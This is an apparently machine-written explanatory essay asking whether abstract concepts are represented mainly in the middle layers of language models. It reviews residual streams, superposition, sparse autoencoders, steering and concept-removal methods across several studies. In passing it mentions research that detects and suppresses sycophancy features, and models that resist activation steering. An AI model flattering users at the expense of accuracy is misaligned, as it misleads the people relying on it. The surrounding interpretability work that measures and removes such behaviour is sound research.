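# Do abstract concepts sit in the middle layers of language models? The evidence from sparse features, and what it means for concept removal

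## What the middle-layer claim says

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It does this in a series of processing steps called layers. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, has 96 of them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have long asked which layers hold which kinds of information. A common answer is that early layers process the surface of the text, the last layers prepare the next word, and abstract concepts such as deception, flattery or a particular country are found somewhere in between. If so, the middle layers look like the place to remove a concept that someone wants a model to stop using.

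### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A vector is a list of numbers, ranging from a few hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at a token position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far.

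A layer works in two steps. The attention step moves information between positions, so that the vector at "she" can pick up what earlier layers worked out about a name ten words before. The MLP step (for multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part of the layer) then works on each position by itself. In the account that *MoRFI* (2026), a paper on identifying features, gives of the update, and leaving out a rescaling that comes before each step, one layer does this:

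b = h + Attention(h)

h′ = b + MLP(b)

Here h is the residual stream before the layer and h′ is the residual stream after it. After the last layer, a final operation turns the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so what layer 5 adds is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between adds its negative. (Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information this way.) Recording the residual stream halfway up the model therefore captures the combined contributions of the whole lower half. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes the residual stream, which contains accumulated information, from the separate outputs of attention and MLP, which show what one component contributed.

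Models have different numbers of layers, so a layer's position is easier to compare as a percentage of the total, called its depth. Layer 16 of 32 is at 50% depth. The middle layers are roughly the middle third, unless a paper defines them otherwise.

### Features as directions

Looking for a concept in a single MLP neuron, a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that one neuron in a small one-layer model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Switching it off to remove Korean would also damage the other three.

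The alternative is to look for features, defined here as directions in the model's activations that each stand for some property of the text. The further an activation vector extends along a direction, the more strongly that property is present. The vector is then a weighted sum of features such as "French" and "legal language". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) adopt this view in *Toy Models of Superposition* and warn that it is not a trivial claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues list later work that describes some structure using subspaces or curved surfaces instead of single directions. An abstract feature responds to a meaning across different wordings, languages or situations, so a feature that responds only to the token "Paris" does not qualify.

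A vector of n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and language models seem to represent many more properties than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed how this can work by training a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. They call this packing of more features than dimensions superposition. It causes interference, because a strong signal along one direction also shows up faintly along its neighbours, but the interference stays low as long as few features are active together. Large models have far more room, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions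 can grow exponentially with n.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap in this way, nobody can read them off the individual numbers in the vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network meant to recover them. Researchers run the language model over a large amount of text, record its activations, usually at a single layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each recorded vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used up to about 34 million features for the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

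Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the basic form in three parts. With x for the recorded vector, and lightly rewritten, they are:

Encoder: f = ReLU(E·x + b)

Decoder: x̂ = D·f + c

Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E, adds an offset b and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function). The result, f, contains one activation for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction (a column of D), then adds up the results and an offset c to produce the rebuilt vector x̂. Training minimizes a loss with two terms. The first, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between x and x̂. The second is the sum of the activations multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses, and it favours solutions that use few features. Without this second term, as Shu and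 colleagues point out, an SAE could reproduce its training data without disentangling anything.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, each of length 1: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.6, 0.8) and C = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, each with an offset of −0.08, while c is zero and λ is 0.1. The model produces x = (−1.2, 1.7).

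The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives −1.20 for A, 2.08 for B and −0.64 for C. The offset lowers these to −1.28, 2.00 and −0.72. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so f = (0, 2, 0) and only B is active. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6), which differs from x by 0.1 in the second number. The loss is 0.1² + 0.1 × 2 = 0.21.

Adding 0.075 of A to 2.125 of B gives an exact reconstruction. Its error is zero, but its penalty is 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22, so the slightly inaccurate reconstruction with one feature has the lower loss. If λ is 0.01 instead, the exact reconstruction has the lower loss, at 0.022 against 0.030. The features an SAE finds at a layer therefore depend partly on the value chosen for λ.

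### Reading, changing and removing a concept

Four terms recur in this literature. Probing is training a simple classifier to read a property from a layer's activations. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives "Does this text mention dogs?" as an example of a question a probe could answer. Steering is changing a model's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from its activations while it runs. Ablation is setting a feature or direction to zero, or to another fixed value, to see what depends on it. Concept removal is making a model stop representing or using one concept while leaving its other abilities intact.

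In the small example, ablating B means subtracting 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) from x, which leaves (0, 0.1). The remaining 0.1 is the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping it, because an experimenter who substitutes the SAE's reconstruction also removes this part, and can't then separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the reconstruction error.

Concept removal can mean suppression, which stops a concept from affecting the output, or, more strongly, erasure, which makes the concept unrecoverable from the activations or weights. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) ask whether existing methods remove knowledge from a model or only stop the model from expressing it. They note that knowledge that survives inside the model can resurface under paraphrased questions or a little retraining. Erasure methods target the representation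 itself. One such method, LEACE, computes a projection that removes all linearly encoded information about a concept while distorting the other directions as little as possible. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations, treats LEACE as the state of the art. Information about the concept that is not linearly encoded can remain.

### The argument and its four premises

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) make the claim in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. They look for features of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, at layer 19 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, about 60% depth, and then either clamp those features to zero or steer against them. Their first reason for choosing this layer was that no other layer of the model had a public SAE. They also say that middle-to-late layers are "generally known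 to encode abstract semantic and behavioral representations", while early layers encode surface patterns and the final ones encode next-token signals, and they report a check of their own. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) puts the claim more cautiously. It takes its features from layer 16 of a vision-language model, Qwen-VL-Chat, which it describes as the middle layer, where abstraction "is hypothesized to be maximal".

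Similar reasoning has led others to choose later layers. *ScopeSAE* (2026) places its ordinary single-layer SAEs at layer 11 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, roughly 75% depth counting from layer 0, and calls this standard practice. Zehavi and colleagues intervene at the fourth layer before the output, around 90% depth in a 32-layer model. They want a layer deep enough for high-level factual information but before the final specialisation in predicting the next token, and they explicitly do not claim that their choice is optimal. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) criticises removal studies for typically picking their layer "without enough evidence".

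Put in its strongest form, the argument for a middle layer needs four premises:

1. Language models represent abstract concepts mainly in their middle layers.
2. A feature that researchers find at a layer belongs to that layer rather than to many.
3. The layer where a concept is easiest to read is a good layer at which to change behaviour.
4. Changing one layer is enough to remove the concept.

If all four hold, a middle layer is the right target for anyone who wants to remove an abstract concept.

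Each premise has some support. Premise 1 is plausible because the model takes in particular tokens at the bottom and has to output particular tokens at the top, so the layers furthest from both ends have the most room to work with meanings. *ScopeSAE* cites similar earlier work by Lad and colleagues, in which early layers mainly assemble tokens into larger units and deeper layers contribute more directly to the prediction.

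Premise 2 is built into the usual method. An SAE trained on layer 16 yields a dictionary for layer 16, and each feature in it is labelled with that layer. The label is informative if the model also computes the concept there, but if the concept was already in the residual stream at layer 8, the label only records which layer the SAE was trained on. *ReSAE* (2026), which proposes a different way to train SAEs at several layers, starts from the observation that separate dictionaries relearn information already predictable from an earlier layer. The model may also spread one feature's computation over several layers, which is called cross-layer superposition.

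The argument for premise 3 is that a linear probe and an MLP neuron both begin by multiplying the activation vector by a set of weights, so what the probe picks up easily should also be easy for the next layer to pick up. An edit should also do the least damage to anything else where the concept stands out most clearly. But the best layer for reading a concept need not be the best layer for changing it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 25, 50, 75 and 100% depth in two small models that had received extra training on a narrow topic. The relevant tokens that could be read off became clearer with depth and were clearest at the last layer, while steering worked best at the middle one. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which studies models that generate text by diffusion, one model steers best at layers below the one where probing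 peaks, but a second model with the same architecture shows no such gap.

Premise 4 depends on the residual stream being a bottleneck. Everything that layer 17 and the layers above it receive from the layers below has to pass through the residual stream at layer 16. An edit there, at every token position, can therefore change all of that input, and it takes far less compute than retraining. Some removal methods still act on several layers. *CRISP* (2025) selects features that are more active on the unwanted material than on the material to keep, then trains the model to suppress them at several chosen layers. Whether an edit is "enough" also depends on the goal, since it can suppress a concept without erasing it.

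### One concept at several depths

An invented example shows why the premises need separate tests. A 32-layer model is given the text "Marie grew up near the Louvre. At home her family spoke", and the likely next word is "French". Suppose the MLP step at layer 6 (19% depth) writes a direction for France into the residual stream at the token "Louvre". An attention head at layer 14 (44%) copies it to the last position, "spoke". A probe at layer 16 (50%) detects France at that position almost without error. Another MLP step, at layer 24 (75%), uses the France direction to raise the probability of "French".

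A researcher who probed the last position layer by layer could correctly report that France is easiest to read at half depth, even though layer 6 writes the France feature and the feature affects the answer at layer 24. Premise 1 can be true of this model while premise 2 is false, because the same feature is present in the residual stream from layer 6 onwards, first at one token and then at two. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which follows concepts through a model's layers, makes a related distinction between the depth at which a model is still constructing a concept and the depth at which the concept is established.

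The researcher then ablates France at layer 16, at the last position. If the account above is right, layer 24 has no France representation to use, and "French" is no longer the top answer. But suppose layer 12 had already derived "the language is French" at the token "Louvre", in a separate direction, and layer 14 copied this along with France. The probe at layer 16 still detects France perfectly, but premise 3 fails because the model can now produce the answer without France, so the ablation hardly changes it.

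Suppose instead that France is needed, but an attention head at layer 20 copies it again from the "Louvre" position, which was not edited. Premise 4 then fails. Editing every position would block this route, but a later MLP step might still recompute France from other information in the residual stream about a museum in Paris.

In both cases the model still writes "French", so the researcher can't tell from the answer alone which premise failed. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in general terms. The model may not use a feature that predicts a property well, and a feature it does use can seem unnecessary when ablated if redundant pathways carry the same information. The researcher would have to probe for France again in the layers above the edit to tell the two cases apart.

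## Where the claim came from

The best-known evidence for abstract features in the middle layers of a large model is the study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues, which Anthropic published in May 2024. (It was not posted on arXiv until May 2026, so some citations may give 2026 as the year.) The researchers chose the middle layer partly because they expected abstract features there, and they trained SAEs at no other depth, so the study supports the middle-layer claim only indirectly.

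### Halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet

Two of the team's three reasons for their choice concern the residual stream. It has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run. Using it also reduces the problem of cross-layer superposition, because the SAE receives the contributions of all earlier layers already combined. Only the third reason concerns depth. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they "reasoned that it is likely to contain interesting, abstract features", and they cite a paper, a research note and a video in support, all by Anthropic researchers. Anthropic does not disclose how many layers Sonnet has, so the location can't be given more precisely than "halfway", or about 50% depth.

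The team trained three SAEs at this location, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest, which leaves the largest with roughly 12 million usable features.

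They included features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and transit infrastructure. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images although the SAEs were trained only on text. One responded both to code with security vulnerabilities and to general discussion of them. These are good reasons to call a feature abstract.

To check its interpretations, the team had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, grade passages from 0 to 3 on how well they matched a feature's description. As a second check, the researchers steered the model by fixing one feature at a chosen value at every token position, while keeping the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They typically had to push a feature outside the range observed in ordinary text to get interesting results, but a value such as 100 times the observed maximum usually made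 the model produce nonsense, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

The study provides solid evidence that a large model represents abstract concepts at half depth, and that changing them there can change what the model writes. It doesn't show whether features for such concepts are more common at half depth than elsewhere, because it doesn't compare depths. That comparison would need similar SAEs at several depths, a random sample of features from each, and a single definition of abstraction for grading them all.

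The paper doesn't claim to have done this. Its authors think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature even in the one layer they studied, and they estimate that collecting the features of all layers would take more compute than training the model did. They also doubt that a feature belongs to one layer, because in their view training often "doesn't really care exactly which layer a feature is implemented in", and they suspect that this may already be true of fairly small models. Reading the residual stream helps capture what earlier layers have contributed to a feature, but an SAE at the midpoint can't capture what later layers add. The study most closely associated with abstract features in the middle layers therefore gives reason to doubt premise 2, that a feature belongs to the layer where researchers find it.

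### Reading neurons in 2022

The paper among the three references is about MLP neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to build language models whose individual neurons would be easier to understand. They changed the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output, to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Multiplying each number by its share makes large values suppress small ones. For example, the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). An input concentrated in one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors giving a feature its own neuron.

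To test whether this worked, some of the researchers judged neurons without knowing which kind of model they came from. They looked at 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading the passages that activated it most, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule could explain at least 80% of the strongest activations. In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers the gap was smaller, with 33% in the ordinary model and 42% in the SoLU model.

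That experiment tested whether neurons have a plausible interpretation. The description of early, middle and late layers comes from a different part of the paper, where Elhage and colleagues explored SoLU models of 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers more freely. In early layers they saw neurons that assemble tokens into words, such as one that fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Three other early neurons fire on the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Late neurons often did the reverse, converting words back into tokens. One in the last layer fires on "st" and raises the probability of "rag", which the model would need to write "stragglers". In the middle layers they found neurons for "more complex, abstract ideas", such as one that appears to fire on numbers only when they count people.

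The authors say they did not attempt to be "rigorous or systematic" here, and they call the overall picture "very preliminary". Except for the neuron in the last layer, they locate these examples only in "early", "middle" or "late" layers. The middle third of a 64-layer model contains about 21 layers, so a reader can't tell whether the most abstract neurons were at 35% depth or 65%. The authors' experience with image-recognition networks, where features at different depths are known to differ, also influenced how they interpreted the pattern.

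The researchers also could not find most of these neurons in ordinary models, so they were describing the features that SoLU pushes onto single neurons. They suspect that SoLU hides other features by making them smaller. In a note added after publication, they became more pessimistic about judging a neuron by its strongest activations. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several others when it fires weakly, so one that looks like a detector for clauses about music may be doing something else most of the time.

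The pattern may still be right, but using it to choose a layer in Sonnet is an informed guess based on a different architecture.

### Features in an eight-layer model

The most direct precedent for the Sonnet study is "Features in an 8-layer Model", a short note by Jermyn, Conerly, Bricken and Templeton, all of whom also worked on the Sonnet study. It appeared in Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of early results. In the introduction, Anthropic asks readers to treat them like results a colleague might share for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

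The four researchers trained SAEs on the MLP activations of an eight-layer transformer. The final layer's features resembled those they had earlier found in a one-layer model. These features fired in simple situations, often on single tokens, and predicted plausible next tokens. Earlier layers had more abstract features, such as one for text with strong emotions. The researchers write that, "very qualitatively", layers 4 to 6 seemed to them to contain the most high-level features, "though we have not done a careful census of ...". They add that this agrees with *Softmax Linear Units*.

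Whether layers 4 to 6 are in the middle depends on whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1. The note lists examples of features from layers 2 to 7 but none from a layer 8. The layer 7 examples include Hebrew, email spam and mathematical notation, which fit the description of the final layer above. So the numbering seems to start at 0, which makes layers 4 to 6 the fifth, sixth and seventh of eight, or 63% to 88% of the way through the model. Only the fifth is in the middle third. If the numbering starts at 1, the range is 50% to 75%.

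The table counts the examples by whether the note ties them to one particular token, such as a comma or the word "him". It assumes that the numbering starts at 0.

| Layer | Depth | Features listed | Tied to one token | Examples of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 3 | 3 | – |
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 63% | 8 | 5 | Causes of death; countries taking actions |
| 5 | 75% | 7 | 5 | Progressive political messages |
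| 6 | 88% | 9 | 1 | Interpersonal conflict; nonverbal communication |
| 7 | 100% | 7 | 1 | Hebrew; Swedish; email spam |

The count is crude. A feature for "him" in emotionally intense passages depends on a lot of context even though it fires on one word, and a feature for Swedish isn't tied to any one word but is hardly an abstract idea. Still, the features closest to the usual notion of an abstract concept are mostly in layer 6, the second to last. Only two features on the list come from the layer at half depth, and both are tied to a single token.

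The researchers were looking preferentially for features that might matter for safety, and they call the result "very much not a random sample", so the list does not show that abstraction peaks at 88%. Such a search tends to find features for emotion, violence and conflict, and the number of features per layer may reflect how long someone looked there. The same caveat applies to the claim about layers 4 to 6, which rests on the same exploration. The list also has a feature for body language and embodied emotion in both layer 5 and layer 6, so even in this list a concept is not always confined to one layer.

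The video adds little that an outsider can check. In it, Olsson, Elhage and Olah discuss the MLP neurons of a 40-layer model, and they put "rough early thoughts" in the title. On the page that introduces its informal recordings, *Transformer Circuit Videos*, the Transformer Circuits Thread group warns that errors are very possible and that viewers should take the videos with "a big grain of salt". *Softmax Linear Units* also includes a 40-layer model and refers to an earlier video on preliminary findings, so the video and the paper may well describe some of the same neurons.

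The three references are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be, because they come from one research group, the note cites the paper as support, and the paper and the video share authors. The Sonnet team's evidence in 2024 was roughly that several experienced people had looked through a number of models and formed similar impressions.

### MLP activations and the residual stream

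The paper and the note also studied a different part of the model, the MLP activations, which each layer computes itself. The Sonnet SAEs take the residual stream as input, where a feature may come from any layer up to that point.

If the note is right that the MLPs in layers 4 to 6 compute the most abstract features, the best place to look for those features in the residual stream is after those layers. At the midpoint of the eight-layer model, the residual stream includes the outputs of layers 0 to 3 but not those of layers 4 to 6, so an SAE trained there would miss what these MLPs contribute.

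It might still find some of the same features. Each MLP works from what is already in the residual stream, so layer 4 could be strengthening a feature that layer 3 wrote in a weaker form. The Sonnet results show that many abstract features are present halfway through at least one large model, though that model can do far more processing in its first half than an eight-layer model can. But the earlier work, taken literally, would have pointed to a somewhat later layer.

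### OpenAI's later layer

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) chose later layers. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model. For the 12-layer GPT-2 small, they used layer 8, which they describe as three quarters of the way through. They wanted a layer near the end that "should contain many features without being specialized for next-token predictions".

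This reasoning is similar to Anthropic's. Both teams expected the richest features to lie some way from the input, and the OpenAI team explicitly wanted to stop before the model's processing shifts to predicting the next token. They differ on how early to stop, by a third of the model's layers.

Unlike the Sonnet study, the OpenAI paper compares layers, though only for GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs at different layers and scored them on several measures. Each SAE had 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at a time.

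One measure was how well simple token patterns could explain a feature. An automated method took passages that activated the feature, cut each down to the shortest ending that still activated it, and tested which tokens in that ending could be replaced with a blank. This produced patterns such as "don't" followed by "stop", which the researchers tested on new text. Features from earlier layers were easier to explain this way, which fits the usual account that early layers stay close to the surface of the text.

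The researchers also measured whether the SAE had found features they expected a good SAE to contain. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, found the single feature that best predicted the answer to each, and averaged the prediction errors. The average error was lower in later layers. Ablating a feature from a later layer also changed the probabilities of fewer output tokens. The researchers describe a difference between earlier and later layers and do not report a peak in the middle.

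Some of the 61 tasks concern sentiment, ethics or a person's occupation, but 21 test only whether a passage contains a particular phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card", and nine test which language it is in. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a layer is rich in abstract features. Other results favoured earlier layers. When the researchers replaced the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction, this damaged the model's predictions more in later layers. The last layer also looked worse than layer 8 in early trials, so they settled on layer 8.

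For GPT-4, the paper reports which layer was chosen and why, and gives some impressions of the features found there. They tended to be more complex than those of GPT-2 small. Some responded to one concept in several languages, and others to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. Responding across languages is one of the signs of abstraction that Templeton and colleagues reported from the middle of Sonnet. The Sonnet features came from about 50% depth and the GPT-4 features from about 83%, so neither result shows that abstract features are specific to one depth. It is more plausible that both models have them over a wide range of depths and that each team found them where it looked.

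### What recent papers cite

By 2025 and 2026, papers often treat the idea as background knowledge, as in the sycophancy study by Bohacek and colleagues, and they cite different sources for it. The concept-removal paper *CRISP* cites the Sonnet study, but as evidence that SAE features can steer a model in interpretable ways. That is a fair reading of the study, but it doesn't establish which layer to use.

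*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) states that early layers tend to capture low-level features and "middle to late layers capture more abstract ones". Its source for this is a 2019 paper by Tenney and colleagues, which predates all of the Anthropic work. "Middle to late" is also too broad to identify which layer to choose, since it includes both the midpoint of Sonnet and the five-sixths point of GPT-4.

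*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) places abstraction in still later layers. It looks for features that correspond to reasoning strategies and trains its main SAEs on the last layer. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, such features were rare at layers 0, 3, 7 and 11 (up to 33% depth) and common at layers 23, 27, 31 and 35 (67% to 100%). Steering with the best of these features worked poorly in shallow layers but worked well after layer 20, or about 58% depth. The paper presents this as consistent with earlier findings that models encode abstract reasoning concepts mainly in deeper layers. It cites two works for those findings, and one of them, a 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues, is also listed as a forerunner by Templeton and colleagues, who looked for abstract features at a different depth.

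In practice, researchers often choose a layer with little reference to these sources. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that researchers who train probes habitually use the final layer, the layer where the probe separates its classes best, or a fixed middle-to-late depth chosen by trial "or convention". The paper objects that none of these methods checks whether a concept's direction has stopped changing from one layer to the next.

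The choice of layer also depends on which SAEs are already available. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which studies models that work against an intervention while it is running, aimed for 60% depth. For Gemma-2-27B, public SAEs existed only at layers 10, 22 and 34 of 46. The researchers tried layers 22 (48%) and 34 (74%) and kept layer 22, where the effect they were studying appeared more often. For Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the available SAE came from layer 50 (63%), but they got better results by adding its features at layer 33 (41%). They acknowledge that choosing layers by outcome could bias the results. Reliance on available SAEs can also make a convention sustain itself, because if SAEs exist mainly for certain layers, most published findings will be about those layers, whatever the others contain.

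A better use of this common assumption is to test it on the model being studied. *Steering Without Breaking* starts from the claim that middle layers are "known to balance representational richness with causal malleability", supports it with one citation, and notes that nobody had checked it for diffusion models. The researchers first trained probes for sentiment and topic at every layer. They then trained SAEs with identical settings at the candidate layers and measured how strongly individual features in each SAE distinguished the categories. Finally, they steered the model at different groups of layers and compared how much the output's sentiment changed. They treat the steering comparison as decisive because the earlier steps only show where a property is easy to read.

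## What counts as an abstract feature, and in which layers it is found

Researchers call a feature abstract for at least five reasons, and where these features are most common depends on the reason. Features shared by many languages are mostly in the early and middle layers of the models studied so far, while features for style and long-range patterns appear well past the middle. There is very little layer-by-layer evidence for concepts such as sarcasm or deception.

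### Five meanings of "abstract"

An abstract feature may respond to:

1. different wordings of one meaning, such as "she is pregnant" and "she is expecting";
2. one meaning in several languages;
3. one meaning in both text and images;
4. both instances of an idea and discussion of it, like the Claude 3 Sonnet feature for security vulnerabilities;
5. something that extends over a long stretch of text, such as its genre.

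The fifth meaning covers two different properties. A feature can stay active for a whole page, or it can depend on evidence from distant parts of the page. A feature for Korean text has only the first property, because one word is usually enough to recognise Korean. A feature for repeated passages has the second, because detecting repetition requires comparing two places in the text.

A feature can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a feature for commas would respond in dozens of languages, but few people would call it abstract.

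### Python, French and sarcasm

A feature for Python code has to fire on very different programs, and it stays active for as long as the code continues. But a single line is often enough to identify Python, so the feature may need little more than a list of typical keywords. It may also fail to fire on the sentence "Python is easy to learn", in which case it responds to Python code but not to discussion of the language.

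A French feature fires on French text whatever the topic or wording, which makes it look very abstract. But it doesn't respond to the same content in other languages, since all it does is distinguish French from them. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about which layers contain the abstract features, because only one of them counts the French feature as abstract.

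Real neurons don't fit either description exactly. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) reports neurons for French and for several programming languages. Many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments. The French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French, so it partly detects things associated with France.

Sarcasm is the hardest of the three. "Great, another meeting" contains no sarcastic word, and the only clue may be a complaint about meetings two paragraphs earlier. A sarcasm feature would have to depend on that clue, although it might be active for only one sentence. An SAE could also find a separate feature that fires on the word "sarcastic" in a book review. Removing that feature would probably not stop the model from writing sarcastically. Deception and flattery raise the same problem, and they are the kind of concept people usually want to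 remove.

### One dictionary for all of BERT

BERT is a 12-layer Google model from 2018 that learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a single sparse dictionary on the activations of all its layers, so they could follow the same feature from layer to layer. They averaged each feature's 1,000 largest activations at every layer and looked for the layer where this average peaked.

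Features that peaked early mostly separated the meanings of one word. At layer 0, one of them fired on "left" in any sense. By layer 2 (17% depth) it fired mainly on the verb, as in "he left America", and by layer 4 (33%) its strongest activations were all on the verb. Using only this feature's activation at layer 4, a simple classifier distinguished the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score of 96.5%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A BERT model further trained to tag parts of speech scored 96.3%.

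Most features that peaked after layer 6 (50%) responded to patterns in phrases and sentences. For ten typical features, Yun and colleagues checked what percentage of the 200 strongest activations at a layer fitted the feature's pattern. Here are six of the ten.

| Pattern | Layer 4 (33%) | Layer 6 (50%) | Layer 8 (67%) | Layer 10 (83%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something unfortunate happened | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
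| Doing or making something again | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| US places written as "city, state" | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 77.5 |
| A list of nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| An institution and its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| A measurement converted in parentheses | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |

Misfortune is the closest thing in the table to an abstract idea, and its feature already fits the pattern well a third of the way through the model. The features that develop last are for formatting conventions. These hand-picked examples can't establish a general trend, but they show that a pattern can appear late without being conceptual.

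The researchers also tested a feature at layer 8 that they describe as detecting several adjectives in a row. Its activation was 9.5 on the original sentence, a line from an album review with adjectives such as "exhilarating" and "thrilling". Replacing these with other enthusiastic adjectives gave 9.2, negative ones gave 8.2, and neutral ones such as "rock" and "electronic" gave 6.2. An unrelated sentence gave 0. The feature does respond across wordings, but it seems to respond more strongly to adjectives that express a judgement, so "adjectives in a row" may not be quite the right description.

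Yun and colleagues' highest category contains features for long-range patterns, such as repeated text (illustrated at layer 10) and the opening of a biography. Their activation curves looked much like those of the phrase-level features, so the researchers had to separate the two groups by reading examples. The curves therefore support a distinction between word meanings and larger patterns, but not between phrases and long-range patterns.

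The paper's summary places abstract concepts in "the later stages" of the network. Later work has cited it in the same way. For example, *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) credits it with showing that deeper layers focus on high-level patterns. Neither mentions a peak in the middle. Most removal studies also use a different kind of model from BERT, one that processes only the text so far and predicts the next token.

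### Context neurons in seven Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues studied MLP neurons instead of sparse features. They used seven Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 70 million parameters and 6 layers to 6.9 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used sparse probing, which trains a classifier to predict a property of the input using only k neurons from a layer. If the classifier does well with k = 1, a single neuron nearly matches the property.

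They probed for more than 100 properties in ten groups. Three of the groups concern the context of a whole text, namely its human language, its programming language and the collection it came from (such as patents or Wikipedia). For these, they averaged each neuron's activation over the text before training the probe. They found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that appear almost entirely dedicated to one context. One, at layer 6 of the 16-layer Pythia 1B (44% depth, counting from layer 0), fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Since "return" is a keyword in many of those languages too, the neuron must be using the surrounding text.

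Early layers, by contrast, showed evidence of superposition. The researchers probed them for 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. In a larger sample of text, individual neurons that had seemed to detect these terms almost perfectly also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding up three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because each neuron fired on different unrelated phrases. In theory, neurons in superposition should have large input weights and strongly negative offsets, and this combination was much more pronounced in the first 25% of layers.

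The study found dedicated context neurons mostly in the middle layers, which doesn't show that most context features are there. A model might represent French with a combination of many neurons at 20% depth and with one neuron at 50% depth. A one-neuron probe would then do poorly at 20% and well at 50%, even if the information were equally available at both. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that context is important enough to get whole neurons, which avoids interference. If so, the middle layers are special partly because of how they store context.

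Dedicated neurons also seem to matter less in larger models. Ablating a single neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest.

One of the paper's negative results concerns falsehood, a property closer to deception. A few neurons were never enough to distinguish false statements from true ones. The probe's accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% at the best layer. Even then, the researchers thought the probe was probably detecting unexpected statements rather than false ones.

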